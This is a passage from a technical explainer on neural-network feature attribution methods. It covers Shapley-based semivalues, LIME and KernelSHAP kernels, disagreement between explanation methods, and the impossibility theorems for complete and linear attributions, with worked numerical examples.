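| Prediction Difference | 1 | 1 | 0 | Complete allocation |
| Patch occlusion | 1 | 1 | 1 if the effect involves the same patch | Uninvolved inputs; complete allocation |
| Gradient×Input | First-order term only | 0 | 0 | Approximation error |
| LRP-ε, with ReLU | First-order term only | 0 | 0 | Approximation error |
| Grad-CAM, for internal features | First-order term only | 0 | 0 | Approximation error |
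| Deep Taylor* | 1 if i pushes up, otherwise 0 | κᵢ/K⁺ if i pushes up, otherwise 0 | zᵢ/Σz⁺ for effects among neurons that push down | Uninvolved inputs |
| LRP-αβ* | α or −β | α or −β times κᵢ/K⁺ | Part of the effects within the opposite group | Uninvolved inputs |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1/\|S\| | 0 | None |
| Deep SHAP* | 1 | 1/\|S\| | 0 | None |
| IG | 1 | κᵢ/K | 0 | None |
| Expected Gradients | 1 | κᵢ/K | 0 | None |
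| DeepLIFT Rescale* | 1 | κᵢ/K | 0 | None |
| DeepLIFT RevealCancel* | 1 | κᵢ/K⁺, halved if the effect involves both groups | 0 | None |

In the row for Deep Taylor, Σz⁺ is the sum of the positive contributions. The weights for Expected Gradients and Prediction Difference apply to each baseline separately, and the methods then average the scores. The three rows with first-order terms refer to an expansion at the input. Gradient×Input would also fail if it were measured from a zero baseline, but it would violate complete allocation instead.

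Deep Taylor's fault is easiest to see in a neuron whose inputs do not interact. Suppose a ReLU neuron has a bias of 2 and receives contributions of 3 and −1, which raise its output from 2 to 4. The ReLU is active throughout, so the contributions have independent effects of 3 and −1. Deep Taylor gives the whole increase of 2 to the first contribution and nothing to the second, so the first contribution's score includes the −1 that belongs to the second. LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1 is also wrong, giving scores of 4 and −2.

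The principles have changed since 2021, when Deng and colleagues used an unbiased baseline as the third principle instead of complete allocation. They wanted all inputs to be at similar distances from their baselines, so that a black baseline would not favour white pixels. IG and both versions of DeepLIFT failed that principle, while Expected Gradients passed. The current principles do not mention the baseline, so IG passes all three even with a black image as its baseline, although it still cannot credit a black pixel.

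The 2025 survey by Deng and colleagues keeps the current principles under new names and again lists six methods that satisfy them.

### From one layer to the whole network

The verdicts on DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP say less than they appear to, because a rule can pass in every layer and still fail for the network as a whole. The two networks f and g that illustrated implementation invariance provide an example. They compute the same function when the inputs are not negative, but at (3, 1) DeepLIFT Rescale gives the inputs 1.5 and −0.5 for f, and 2 and −1 for g. Now build a larger network that computes x₁ + g − f. Since f and g always cancel, its output is x₁, and x₂ has no effect on it. But DeepLIFT Rescale divides the credit in each part separately:

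- x₁ gets 3 + 2 − 1.5 = 3.5.
- x₂ gets −1 + 0.5 = −0.5.

The scores sum to 3, as they should, but x₂ receives credit it should not, which violates the second principle. IG, applied to the whole network, gives 3 and 0. The example shows that DeepLIFT's result for one layer does not carry over to the whole network. The network is artificial, so the example does not show how often trained networks cause such errors.

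In their 2025 survey, Deng and colleagues list DeepLIFT Rescale among the six methods that satisfy their principles, but also among the methods to use with care. The theorem behind SHAP sets conditions that include consistency, and DeepLIFT Rescale does not satisfy all of them.

The case against Deep Taylor is stronger because it does not rely only on the three principles. The survey reports a theoretical analysis which found that Deep Taylor reduces to Gradient×Input if its baselines are constant. If the baselines may depend on the input, someone can choose them to produce almost any scores.

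Some methods, such as Deep Taylor, pass credit back using only non-negative fractions. In a deep network, multiplying many of these fractions together pushes the scores towards a nearly fixed pattern. This pattern depends little on the class the scores are supposed to explain or on the weights in the later layers.

### Do the principles predict better scores?

Deng and colleagues ran three sets of experiments. The first checked the formulas by rebuilding each method's scores from first- and second-order Taylor terms, using two models trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One was a polynomial of degree two, which these terms describe exactly. The other was the three-layer sigmoid network mentioned earlier, with errors of up to 2.69%.

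| Method | Error on the polynomial | Error on the network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 2.46% |
| Patch occlusion, 2 × 2 pixels | 0 | 2.36% |
| Prediction Difference | 0 | 2.69% |
| IG | 0.12% | 0.82% |
| Expected Gradients | 0.16% | 0.90% |
| Shapley value | 0 | 1.18% |

The small errors for IG and Expected Gradients on the polynomial come from approximating an integral with a finite number of steps. The zeros for Gradient×Input are uninformative because its theorem expresses the score as the same product of gradient and input. The experiment left out Grad-CAM and all six backward rules. The backward rules' formulas describe single layers, so the researchers could not test them the same way.

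The second set of experiments compared the number of principles each method satisfies with its infidelity, a measure of how badly the scores predict changes in the output when parts of the input are altered. The researchers removed square regions from MNIST images and used two three-layer sigmoid networks, one of them convolutional. Methods that satisfied all three principles usually had lower infidelity.

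This supports the principles, but the measure overlaps with one of them, complete allocation. When a square covers several pixels, infidelity compares the sum of their scores with the actual change in the output, and complete allocation also concerns sums of scores. In the lamp with two switches, occlusion gives each switch a score of 1, which predicts a fall of 2 when both are removed. The actual fall is 1, so occlusion does badly on this comparison for the same reason that it violates complete allocation. But if only one switch is removed, occlusion predicts the fall exactly, while the Shapley value predicts only half of it.

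The third set of experiments used photographs from ImageNet and two larger classifiers, VGG-16 and VGG-19. The researchers used images where a human-drawn box around the object covered less than 33% of the picture. If the box contained m pixels, they selected the m pixels with the highest scores and measured what fraction fell inside the box. Methods that satisfied all three principles did slightly better on average.

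This is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a network may rely on something outside the box, as the truck classifier did with the logo. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a method with low infidelity does not necessarily satisfy the principles.

The relationship between principles and performance also does not depend much on the exact principles chosen. In 2021, Deng and colleagues had already reported a positive correlation on MNIST and ImageNet, using a different third principle. Grad-CAM then satisfied all three principles and IG only two, whereas in the later paper IG satisfies all three and Grad-CAM only two. The experiments therefore suggest that methods with more reasonable weights tend to do better, but they do not show that these three principles are the right ones.

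### Many divisions pass

The three principles do not determine how to divide a joint effect. In the study room, they require the book to get its independent effect of 3, and the book, the desk and the lamp to share the remaining 2. But they allow any split that adds up to 2.

| Rule for the joint effect | Book | Desk | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 3⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ |
| Everything to the desk | 3 | 2 | 0 |
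| Everything to the lamp | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Everything to the book | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 to the desk, −8 to the lamp | 3 | 10 | −8 |

The methods in all five rows account for every effect, give nothing to uninvolved inputs and allocate each effect completely. Even a method that gave the whole interaction effect to one randomly chosen input from each interacting set would satisfy these principles in every network, although its heat maps would change with each run.

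In game theory, the Harsanyi set is the collection of all divisions in which every input's share of each dividend is between 0 and 1. The first four rows of the table belong to it, but the last does not because it uses a negative share. The three principles therefore allow more divisions than the Harsanyi set contains.

The principles don't include a condition like Shapley's symmetry axiom, which would rule out the rows that treat the desk and the lamp differently. Symmetry alone would still allow a rule that gives the whole 2 to the book. It forces equal shares only when combined with linearity.

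Deng and colleagues do not present their principles as a complete definition of a good attribution. In the 2025 survey, they argue more generally that existing principles of this kind can rule out unfaithful methods but cannot prove a method faithful. For example, a developer who wanted to know whether the desk mattered to the classifier could get 0, ⅔, 2 or 10 from rules in the table that all satisfy the principles.

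## How much does the explanation change when the weights change?

The desk in the study room gets a score of ⅔ from the Shapley value and 2 from occlusion. Occlusion measures the effect of adding the desk only to the set of all the other objects, while the Shapley value averages this effect over every set of other objects. Both are semivalues, which are weighted averages of an input's marginal contributions. The weights depend only on how many inputs are already present.

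*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the axioms that define semivalues. Like the Shapley value, semivalues satisfy linearity, symmetry and the null-input axiom. They also satisfy monotonicity, so an input that never lowers the output cannot get a negative score. They do not require completeness.

### From a probability to a weight

Suppose we measure the marginal contribution of input i after switching on each other input with probability p, independently of the rest. Adding i produces the joint effect of a set S only if the other |S| − 1 members are already present, which happens with probability p^(|S|−1). This probability is therefore the allocation weight of i:

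aᵢ = Σ p^(|S|−1) · H(S), summed over all sets S that contain i.

With p = 1, all the other inputs are present and the rule is occlusion. With p = ½, every set of other inputs is equally likely and the rule is the Banzhaf value, which John Banzhaf proposed in 1965 to measure voting power.

Other semivalues average over many values of p. If every p from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average of p^(|S|−1) is 1/|S|, which is the Shapley weight. Beta Shapley (2022) draws p from a beta distribution, whose two parameters determine whether small or large sets count more.

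| Semivalue | \|S\| = 1 | \|S\| = 2 | \|S\| = 3 | \|S\| = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta Shapley (4, 1), favours small sets | 1 | 1/5 | 1/15 | 1/70 |
| Banzhaf | 1 | ½ | ¼ | 1/16 |
| Shapley | 1 | ½ | ⅓ | 1/5 |
| Beta Shapley (1, 4), favours large sets | 1 | 4/5 | ⅔ | ½ |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Completeness requires the weights of the |S| members to sum to 1, so the average of p^(|S|−1) must be 1/|S| for every size |S|. Only the uniform distribution has these averages, so the Shapley value is the only complete semivalue. By contrast, the Banzhaf scores for a joint effect of five inputs add up to only 5/16 of the effect.

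All semivalues treat independent effects the same way, and the Shapley and Banzhaf values also agree on joint effects of two inputs. The choice between these two therefore matters only if the network has joint effects of three or more inputs, and it matters most when many inputs are involved. In a joint effect of ten words, each word gets 1/10 of the effect under the Shapley value and 1/512 under the Banzhaf value.

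### When the ranking reverses

Different weights can also change which input ranks first. Let f = x₁ + 3.6·x₂x₃x₄, with all inputs equal to 1 and all baselines 0. Every semivalue gives x₁ its independent effect of 1. The Shapley value ranks x₂ above x₁ because it gives x₂ a third of 3.6, or 1.2, while the Banzhaf value gives x₂ only a quarter, or 0.9, and ranks it below x₁. The same reversal occurs for any coefficient between 3 and 4.

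Rescaling the Banzhaf scores to satisfy completeness does not make the two rules equivalent, because multiplying all scores by a constant leaves their order unchanged. The Banzhaf scores here sum to 3.7, and if we scale them up to the required 4.6, x₂ still ranks below x₁.

For a fixed p, the score of x₂ is 3.6p², which exceeds 1 when p is above about 0.53. The right value of p depends on the question. It should be close to 1 for predicting what happens if one sensor fails while the others keep working. If many inputs are often missing, a lower p fits better. The Shapley value is the natural choice if the scores have to work as shares of the output, but this requirement is unrelated to how many inputs will be missing in practice.

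### LIME and KernelSHAP

Other methods use weights of this kind implicitly. KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values, fits a linear model to the network's outputs on masked copies of the input, as LIME does. The two methods differ mainly in the kernel, the function that decides how much each masked copy counts in the fit.

Li and colleagues give a formula linking the kernel to the semivalue. The weight of a copy that keeps s of the d inputs should be the average of p^(s−1) · (1 − p)^(d−s−1). When p is uniform, this average is proportional to (s − 1)!(d − s − 1)!, which is KernelSHAP's kernel. KernelSHAP also requires the fit to be exact when all or none of the inputs are present, so its scores are complete. When p = ½, the formula gives every copy the same weight.

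The weights in LIME's kernel instead fall as copies get further from the original, usually exponentially with the squared distance. The next table shows a simplified kernel of this type, in which each masked input halves the weight. The weights in each row are scaled so that a copy with five of the ten inputs present has a weight of 1.

| Inputs present | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
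| KernelSHAP | 70 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 70 |
| Banzhaf | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Simplified LIME | 1/16 | ¼ | 1 | 4 | 16 |

KernelSHAP puts most weight on copies that are nearly empty or nearly complete, while the LIME-style kernel gives almost no weight to the empty ones. If the fit uses every masked copy and does not penalise large coefficients, the halving kernel gives exactly the semivalue with p = ⅔. The score of x₂ in the example is then 3.6 × 4/9 = 1.6, compared with 1.2 from KernelSHAP. A narrower kernel moves p towards 1 and the scores towards those of occlusion. LIME users who adjust the kernel width therefore also change how the method divides joint effects, probably without knowing it.

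A good fit by LIME's linear model does not show that its scores are right. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tests the effect of replacing numerical columns with ranges, such as ages 30 to 40. LIME's scores changed, but the linear model's R² stayed essentially constant, so a user who checked only the fit would have missed the change.

LIME's linear fit may also hide differences between models. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compares explanations across models that perform about equally well. With SHAP, pairs of models had different top inputs in 10–12% of cases. With LIME, the top inputs almost never differed, and all 27 models of wine quality had the same one for essentially every test case. According to the paper, the wine models may really rely on the same input because the dataset is simple, but LIME's linear models also tend to pick the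 same dominant input. Agreement between LIME explanations is therefore weak evidence that two models work alike.

Sampling adds noise to all these methods. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* that researchers can usually evaluate only a tiny fraction of the 2ᵈ sets. They show that estimators based on averages and those based on regression have the same main source of error, which depends on how the method samples sets and how well a simpler function approximates v. Two programs can therefore give different scores even if they estimate the same Shapley values.

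### Choosing the weights by their results

If no set of weights is right for every purpose, we can pick the weights that do best on a chosen test. In *WeightedSHAP*, Kwon and Zou (2022) use a test that reveals the inputs one at a time, starting with the highest score. After each step, they measure the gap between the model's actual prediction and the prediction expected from the revealed inputs alone. The sum of the gaps is small if the ranking puts the most informative inputs first.

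One simulation used a linear model with 100 inputs and a correlation of 0.6 between each pair. The sum of the gaps was 1.65 for the Shapley value, 1.49 for an occlusion-type score that uses only the largest sets, and 0.77 for WeightedSHAP. The occlusion-type score ranked the inputs better than the Shapley value did but was the hardest to estimate accurately, which is a practical reason to average over several set sizes.

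The improvement is less impressive than it looks. The method picks the weights with the smallest sum of gaps from a list that includes the Shapley weights, so it can't do worse than the Shapley value on that test, as Kwon and Zou state. They also report gains on a related measure that the method did not optimise directly. On the airfoil dataset, the first ten inputs in WeightedSHAP's order gave a mean squared error of 0.53, which the Shapley order never reached.

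The simulation's result also depends on the value function. Kwon and Zou model absent inputs with the conditional expectation, which creates joint effects between correlated inputs even in a linear model. With the marginal expectation, a linear model has no joint effects, so all semivalues would give the same scores. The simulation therefore shows that the Shapley weights can rank correlated inputs poorly, but it doesn't show that they misrepresent how the model combines its inputs.

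### Giving up other axioms

Several papers from 2026 look beyond semivalues. Li and colleagues use two four-player games to argue against linearity. In each game, adding the players in order of their Shapley values gives the highest possible sum of the payoffs at each step. When the two games are added together, the same procedure gives the lowest possible sum. A random search found this example instantly, so such cases are not hard to find.

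Their alternative approximates v(S) by a constant plus the scores of the inputs in S, and picks the scores that minimise the sum of |error|^q over all sets. With q = 2 this is the Banzhaf value. Other values of q give rules that are neither linear nor complete. Li and colleagues tested them on 12 datasets, measuring how quickly the output rose as they added the inputs in ranked order. The rule with q = 5 beat the Banzhaf value on 11 datasets, by 0.3% to 34%, and beat the best of ten Beta Shapley versions on eight. All the models were small ensembles of decision trees, so it is unclear whether the gains extend to neural networks.

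The **least core** keeps completeness but gives up linearity. It requires every set of inputs to receive at least as much as it produces alone, v(S) − v(∅). If no scores satisfy this for every set, it allows all sets the same shortfall ε and makes ε as small as possible. Applied to the set of all inputs except i, this condition limits the score of i to at most its occlusion score plus ε. The least core often allows many answers. For the lamp with two switches, it permits any split into non-negative shares. Users therefore need a further rule, such as choosing the most equal split.

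In *Seeing Through Distractions*, Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) use the least core to score image regions that help a class when most of the picture is masked but hurt it in the full picture. They trained a network to recognise dogs, cats and birds, with a red marker on every dog image and on 30% of the cat images. For most of 100 cat images, the marker's Shapley score was higher than its least-core score. In a natural photograph of a stove, the fire scored 3.60 under the Shapley value and 0.85 under the least core. Adding the fire to a partly masked image in which the stove was already clear lowered the stove logit from 9.00 to 7.80.

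The Shapley scores in these examples aren't necessarily wrong, because the fire does raise the stove logit when little else is visible, and the Shapley value averages over such cases. Nagarajan and colleagues kept only natural regions whose effect changed from positive to negative, so their results can't be used to estimate how often the two rules differ on ordinary images. They also prove that semivalues come closer to the least core in such cases as large sets get more weight, provided the region's average contribution never rises as more of the image becomes visible.

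*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives up the symmetry axiom. The user specifies that some inputs must come before others, such as education before occupation, and the method averages only over orders that meet these constraints. In each order, the joint effect of a group of inputs goes to whichever of them comes last, so an input that must come before another in the group gets none of it. The user can also make some inputs more likely to come late without requiring it.

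Lee and colleagues tested the rule on a neural network that predicts income from 12 census columns. The scores changed noticeably when they replaced a simple set of constraints with a more detailed one, partly suggested by an AI system. Adding or removing a single constraint usually moved the scores by less than 5%, but a few constraints moved them much more. Lee and colleagues offer this sensitivity test as a way to find which assumptions need checking. It does not measure whether the scores are accurate. A follow-up by Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, allows priorities that vary in strength or form a cycle. Applied to a group of language models, it again gave substantially different valuations for different priorities.

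In *ESENSC*, Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026) mainly want to save computation. For each input, their rule averages the change in v from adding it to the empty set and the change in v from adding it last to complete the full set. It then adds the same amount to the score of every input for which at least one of these changes is non-zero, so that the scores sum to the correct total. With 20 inputs, this takes 42 evaluations of v instead of about a million. The result exactly equals the Shapley value if no joint effect involves more than two inputs.

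ESENSC's scores were close to exact Shapley scores on housing data, for both a neural network and boosted trees. But only eight of the inputs were real, and the researchers added random noise inputs to get more. The two rules differ because of large joint effects between inputs, and inputs that contain no information are unlikely to create many of these. ESENSC can also miss inputs that matter only when some, but not all, of the others are present. If a network outputs 1 whenever at least two of its four inputs are present, the output doesn't change when one input is added to the empty set or removed from the full set. ESENSC is therefore undefined, while the Shapley value gives each input ¼.

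The next table applies the rules to f = x₁ + 3.6·x₂x₃x₄.

| Rule | Axiom given up | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | None | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Banzhaf value | Completeness | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Best fit with q = 5 | Linearity and completeness | 1 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Least core, most equal split | Linearity | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Priority-aware, x₂ before x₄ | Symmetry | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
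| ESENSC | Linearity | 0.55 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 |

ESENSC gives x₁ only 0.55 because of a joint effect that doesn't involve x₁. The two changes for x₂, x₃ and x₄ average 1.8 each, which makes the total too high, and the rule subtracts the excess equally from all four inputs. This violates the principle from Deng and colleagues that an effect should go only to the inputs that produce it. If we apply ESENSC to the two terms of f separately and add the results, we get the Shapley scores of 1 and 1.2, so the rule also violates linearity.

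### Grouping pixels and words

The division of credit also depends on what counts as one input. An image can be divided into pixels or larger segments, and a text into words or the shorter tokens that language models process. Suppose a network outputs 1 if a photograph shows a bird and the whole sky behind it, and 0 if any part is missing. If the sky is one segment, the Shapley value gives the bird 1/2. If the sky is split into nine segments, the bird gets 1/10 and the sky gets 9/10 in total, although the network and the photograph are the same.

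Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, trace such conflicts to joint effects that include some members of a group but not others. They define a separate score for a group G, which counts only effects that involve all of its members:

φ(G) = Σ (|G|/|S|) · H(S), summed over all sets S that contain every member of G.

The members' Shapley scores can add up to a different number, and the difference comes entirely from effects that involve only part of the group. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) states the same condition. A third option is to merge the group into a single input and recalculate the Shapley value. The study room example shows how much the three results can differ.

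| Group | Members' Shapley scores added up | Shapley score after merging | φ(G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk and lamp | 1⅓ | 1 | 1⅓ |
| Book and desk | 4⅓ | 4 | 1⅓ |

By this standard, the desk and the lamp form a good unit because they affect the output only together. The book and the desk do not, since φ(G) leaves out the book's independent effect of 3. Zheng and colleagues use such gaps to judge whether a group is a faithful unit. They report that the results match human intuition for text, images and Go, but this agreement is closer to evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness.

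Merging inputs can also change the scores of inputs outside the group. When the desk and the lamp become one input, the book's score rises from 3⅔ to 4. *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM* (2023) shows that with Shapley-based scores, either a group's score is the sum of its members' scores or the scores of other inputs depend on the grouping. The Banzhaf value avoids part of the problem, because merging two inputs always gives them the sum of their separate Banzhaf scores. But this doesn't hold for larger groups, and the scores of other inputs can still change. In the study room, the book's Banzhaf score rises from 3½ to 4.

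### How often do methods disagree in practice?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The data scientists cared most about which inputs ranked highest, the order of those inputs and the signs of their scores. All but one thought that the raw scores of different methods were not directly comparable.

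The researchers then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, Gradient×Input, SmoothGrad and IG. On a network trained to classify news articles, they looked at the 11 highest-scoring words from each method. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words had the same position in both lists.

This measure is very strict. If two lists are identical except that one has an extra word at the top, every later word moves down a place and the agreement is zero. But more lenient measures can show high agreement by chance. One dataset, about whether defendants would reoffend, had only seven inputs, and the researchers compared the top five, so two random lists would share 71% of their top five on average. Rank correlation over all seven inputs avoids this problem, and it was negative for multiple defendants in 10 of the 15 pairs of methods.

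Much of the disagreement on the tabular data was between two pairs of methods. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient×Input agreed strongly with IG. This split is expected from the formulas, because only Gradient×Input and IG multiply the slope by the input's value or its change from the baseline. Even in a linear model, an input with a steep slope and a value near zero ranks high with the first pair and low with the second.

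For images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90, while IG and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001. LIME and KernelSHAP scored a few large segments, while the gradient methods scored individual pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain the gap, but the experiment can't confirm it because the two pairs differed in method as well as in what they scored.

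Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two methods reveals something about the methods only if they share a value function, baseline, path and distribution of altered inputs. They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same inputs. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) points out that changing the baseline alone can make an important input irrelevant. Users rarely have a procedure for making such checks. In 86% of responses to conflicting explanations in an online study by Krishna and colleagues, participants either relied on arbitrary habits, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

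More recent comparisons are mixed. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) finds a very strong correlation between the overall rankings of DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP, a gradient-based estimate of Shapley scores, though a few channels differed substantially. In the case studies of *XALIGN* (2026), TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME sometimes disagreed on the sign or size of the attribution for the same range of values. *XALIGN* treats agreement between methods as a practical sign that an explanation is robust. This seems reasonable for methods that work differently, but TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values. If they agree, the calculation is probably accurate, but their agreement isn't evidence that a joint effect should be divided equally.

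Developers can change the model instead of choosing between explanations. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to the training objective, so that developers can decide how much disagreement to accept. Occlusion, IG and the Shapley value agree completely on a linear model if they use the same baseline, so training for agreement probably favours networks with weaker joint effects. That could make the network easier to explain, but it would not show which explanation of the original network was right.

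## Can a fair attribution still mislead about the model?

Suppose the Shapley value or Integrated Gradients (IG) gives a loan applicant's income a positive score. We can't safely conclude that a higher income would raise the model's output further. Many people trust these methods more than the plain gradient because they satisfy completeness and linearity, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this kind of conclusion is unsafe for any method with both properties. They consider an attribution useful if someone can tell from the scores how the output responds when an input moves a little from its actual value.

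### One score, three slopes

The problem appears even with a single input, where there is no credit to divide. If the input is x = 3 and the baseline is 0, completeness requires the score to be f(3) − f(0).

| Function | f(0) | f(3) | Score | Near x = 3 the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(x, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | stays flat |
| x/3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | rises |
| Rises to 3 at x = 1, then falls by 1 per unit | 0 | 1 | 1 | falls |

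The first row is the earlier saturation example, where the gradient of zero looked like a fault. For someone who wants to know whether a small change in x matters, zero is the right answer and the IG score of 1 is misleading.

Two functions can also behave identically near an input and get different scores. A function that starts at −4, rises to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat is identical to min(x, 1) near x = 3, but it gets a higher score of 5.

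### The theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the problem as a statistical test. They fix an input i, a distance δ and two possible behaviours of the output while xᵢ stays within δ of its actual value, such as "flat" and "rising". A test is a rule, possibly with some randomness, for choosing between the two from the attribution scores. Its specificity is the probability that it correctly classifies a flat model, and its sensitivity is the same probability for a rising model. Each is the lowest such probability over all models in the class that behave that way.

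The theorem is that for every complete and linear attribution method and every such test,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin already gives ½ + ½ = 1, and always answering "rising" gives 0 + 1 = 1. No test based on the scores can therefore guarantee a better result than guessing.

The theorem needs two assumptions:

- **Room around the input.** The input can vary over an interval that extends beyond δ on both sides, and the baseline has some chance of falling in the outer part of that interval.
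- **A rich class of models.** The class contains functions that follow either behaviour near xᵢ and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks qualify if the two behaviours are themselves piecewise linear.

Linearity here means only that if f is a sum of functions of one input each, each input's score must equal the score it would get from its own function alone.

The proof builds a model that depends only on input i. By linearity and completeness, the score of i is then f(x) minus the average output over the baseline, and every other input scores zero. The model follows the chosen behaviour near xᵢ and a straight line further away, and we can adjust the line's slope until the average baseline output gives i any score we like. Bilodeau and colleagues build two models this way, one flat near xᵢ and one rising, and give i a score of zero in both. If a test returns "rising" with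 probability h given these scores, it is correct for the flat model with probability 1 − h and for the rising model with probability h, which add up to 1.

These models have no joint effects, so dividing joint effects differently would not help. The argument also applies to occlusion and the Banzhaf value. Neither is complete, but both give the same score as the Shapley value for a function of one input.

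A method isn't necessarily more reliable just because the theorem doesn't apply to it. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) is neither complete nor linear, so the theorem doesn't cover it. But it learns its scores by comparing inputs with each other, so when there is only one input, the score stays at zero whatever the function is.

### How often is the sign wrong?

A worst-case result does not show whether the scores are informative about typical models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the family f(x) = a·xⁿ − x at x = 1, with n at least 2 and the coefficient a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that if the average of xⁿ over the baseline is between ½ and 1, the score and the slope have opposite signs with probability between ¼ and ½.

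For example, let n = 2 and let the baseline be −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. The slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1 and the score is 0.36a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens about 31% of the time.

However, the proof assumes that the average baseline value is zero. The statement omits this condition, and the result fails without it. If the baseline is always 0.8, the average of x² is still 0.64, but the score becomes 0.36a − 0.2. The signs then differ only about 2% of the time, because a baseline of 0.8 is so close to the input that the change in the model's output between them usually has the same sign as the slope.

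### The experiments

Bilodeau and colleagues then tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They trained ten networks per dataset and explained each network's output on 20 test examples. To find the correct answers, they moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output.

- **Recourse.** Does the output tend to be higher when the input increases than when it decreases? The test answers yes if the score is above a threshold.
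- **Spurious features.** Does the output vary unusually strongly with this input, compared with the variation for other examples? The test answers yes if the size of the score is above a threshold.

Bilodeau and colleagues used 40 thresholds per task to plot the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms. SHAP and IG were close to random guessing in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, though they also failed in many cases. On images, all the methods were close to random guessing. The researchers suspect that the networks for tabular data were simpler, so the slope at one point remained a good guide to the network's behavior nearby.

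The recourse test is unfair to SHAP and IG in one respect. For a linear model, IG gives wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), so the sign of the score depends on both wᵢ and whether the input is above or below the baseline. The researchers centred the tabular inputs at zero, so with a baseline of zero, IG would do badly on the test even for a linear model. Dividing the score by xᵢ − x′ᵢ would recover the slope wᵢ exactly. IG generally did better when the baseline was the minimum of every input, probably partly because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is then never negative.

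### A different question needs a different measurement

The main reply to the theorem is that the scores measure the change from a baseline. A score of 1 for min(x, 1) is correct in that sense, and wrong only if someone reads it as a prediction about small changes in x. Bilodeau and colleagues object to this predictive reading, which they find in applied work. For instance, one study of cancer trials took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patient survival. The theorem doesn't strictly cover that case, since a criterion is either applied or dropped and the proof needs inputs with more than a few possible values. But the inference can still fail, because a Shapley value can also be zero when positive and negative contributions cancel.

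With a baseline close to the input, the two questions can have nearly the same answer. If the baseline always lies within δ of the input, the theorem's first assumption fails. As the baseline approaches the input, the IG score divided by the distance between them approaches the gradient, if the gradient is continuous there. However, the scores then no longer explain why the output differs from the output for a black image or an average applicant.

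The gradient is also reliable only for small enough changes to the input, and how small depends on the network. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it rules out some of the predictions the model could otherwise make on a random sample of inputs. Gradients are uninformative in this sense if we know only that the model is differentiable, because its slope could change immediately beside x. They become informative if we also know bounds on the gradient's size and rate of change.

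Günther and colleagues prove that Shapley scores are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and informative for trees of limited depth. The negative result covers even sums of one-input trees, where an input's Shapley score is exactly its term in the sum minus that term's average. These scores are completely accurate about the data point x, yet they rule out nothing about the model's predictions on a random sample of other data points. Informativeness is a weak requirement, so failing it is a stronger reason to distrust the scores for complex models than meeting it is to trust them for simple ones.

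The most direct way to find out how a network responds near x is to run it there. For the spurious-feature task, Bilodeau and colleagues propose trying n random values of the input within the interval of length δ and checking whether the output moves. Suppose that the output can change by at most L per unit of input. A deviation of size ε then can't be a narrow spike, because the output needs some distance to rise and fall. According to their formula, n random values detect it with probability

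1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

and the procedure never raises a false alarm. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs detect the deviation 92% of the time. (If the deviation peaks at the edge of the interval, the fraction 2ε/(Lδ) is halved and the same detection rate takes about 11 runs.)

The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 runs. The calculation also needs a value for L, which may be large or unknown for a real network. But people often have a specific change in mind, and checking it takes far fewer runs. Kauffmann and colleagues, for example, used attribution scores to decide what to test, then queried the model directly by inserting a logo into every truck photograph.

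### Completeness against local dependence

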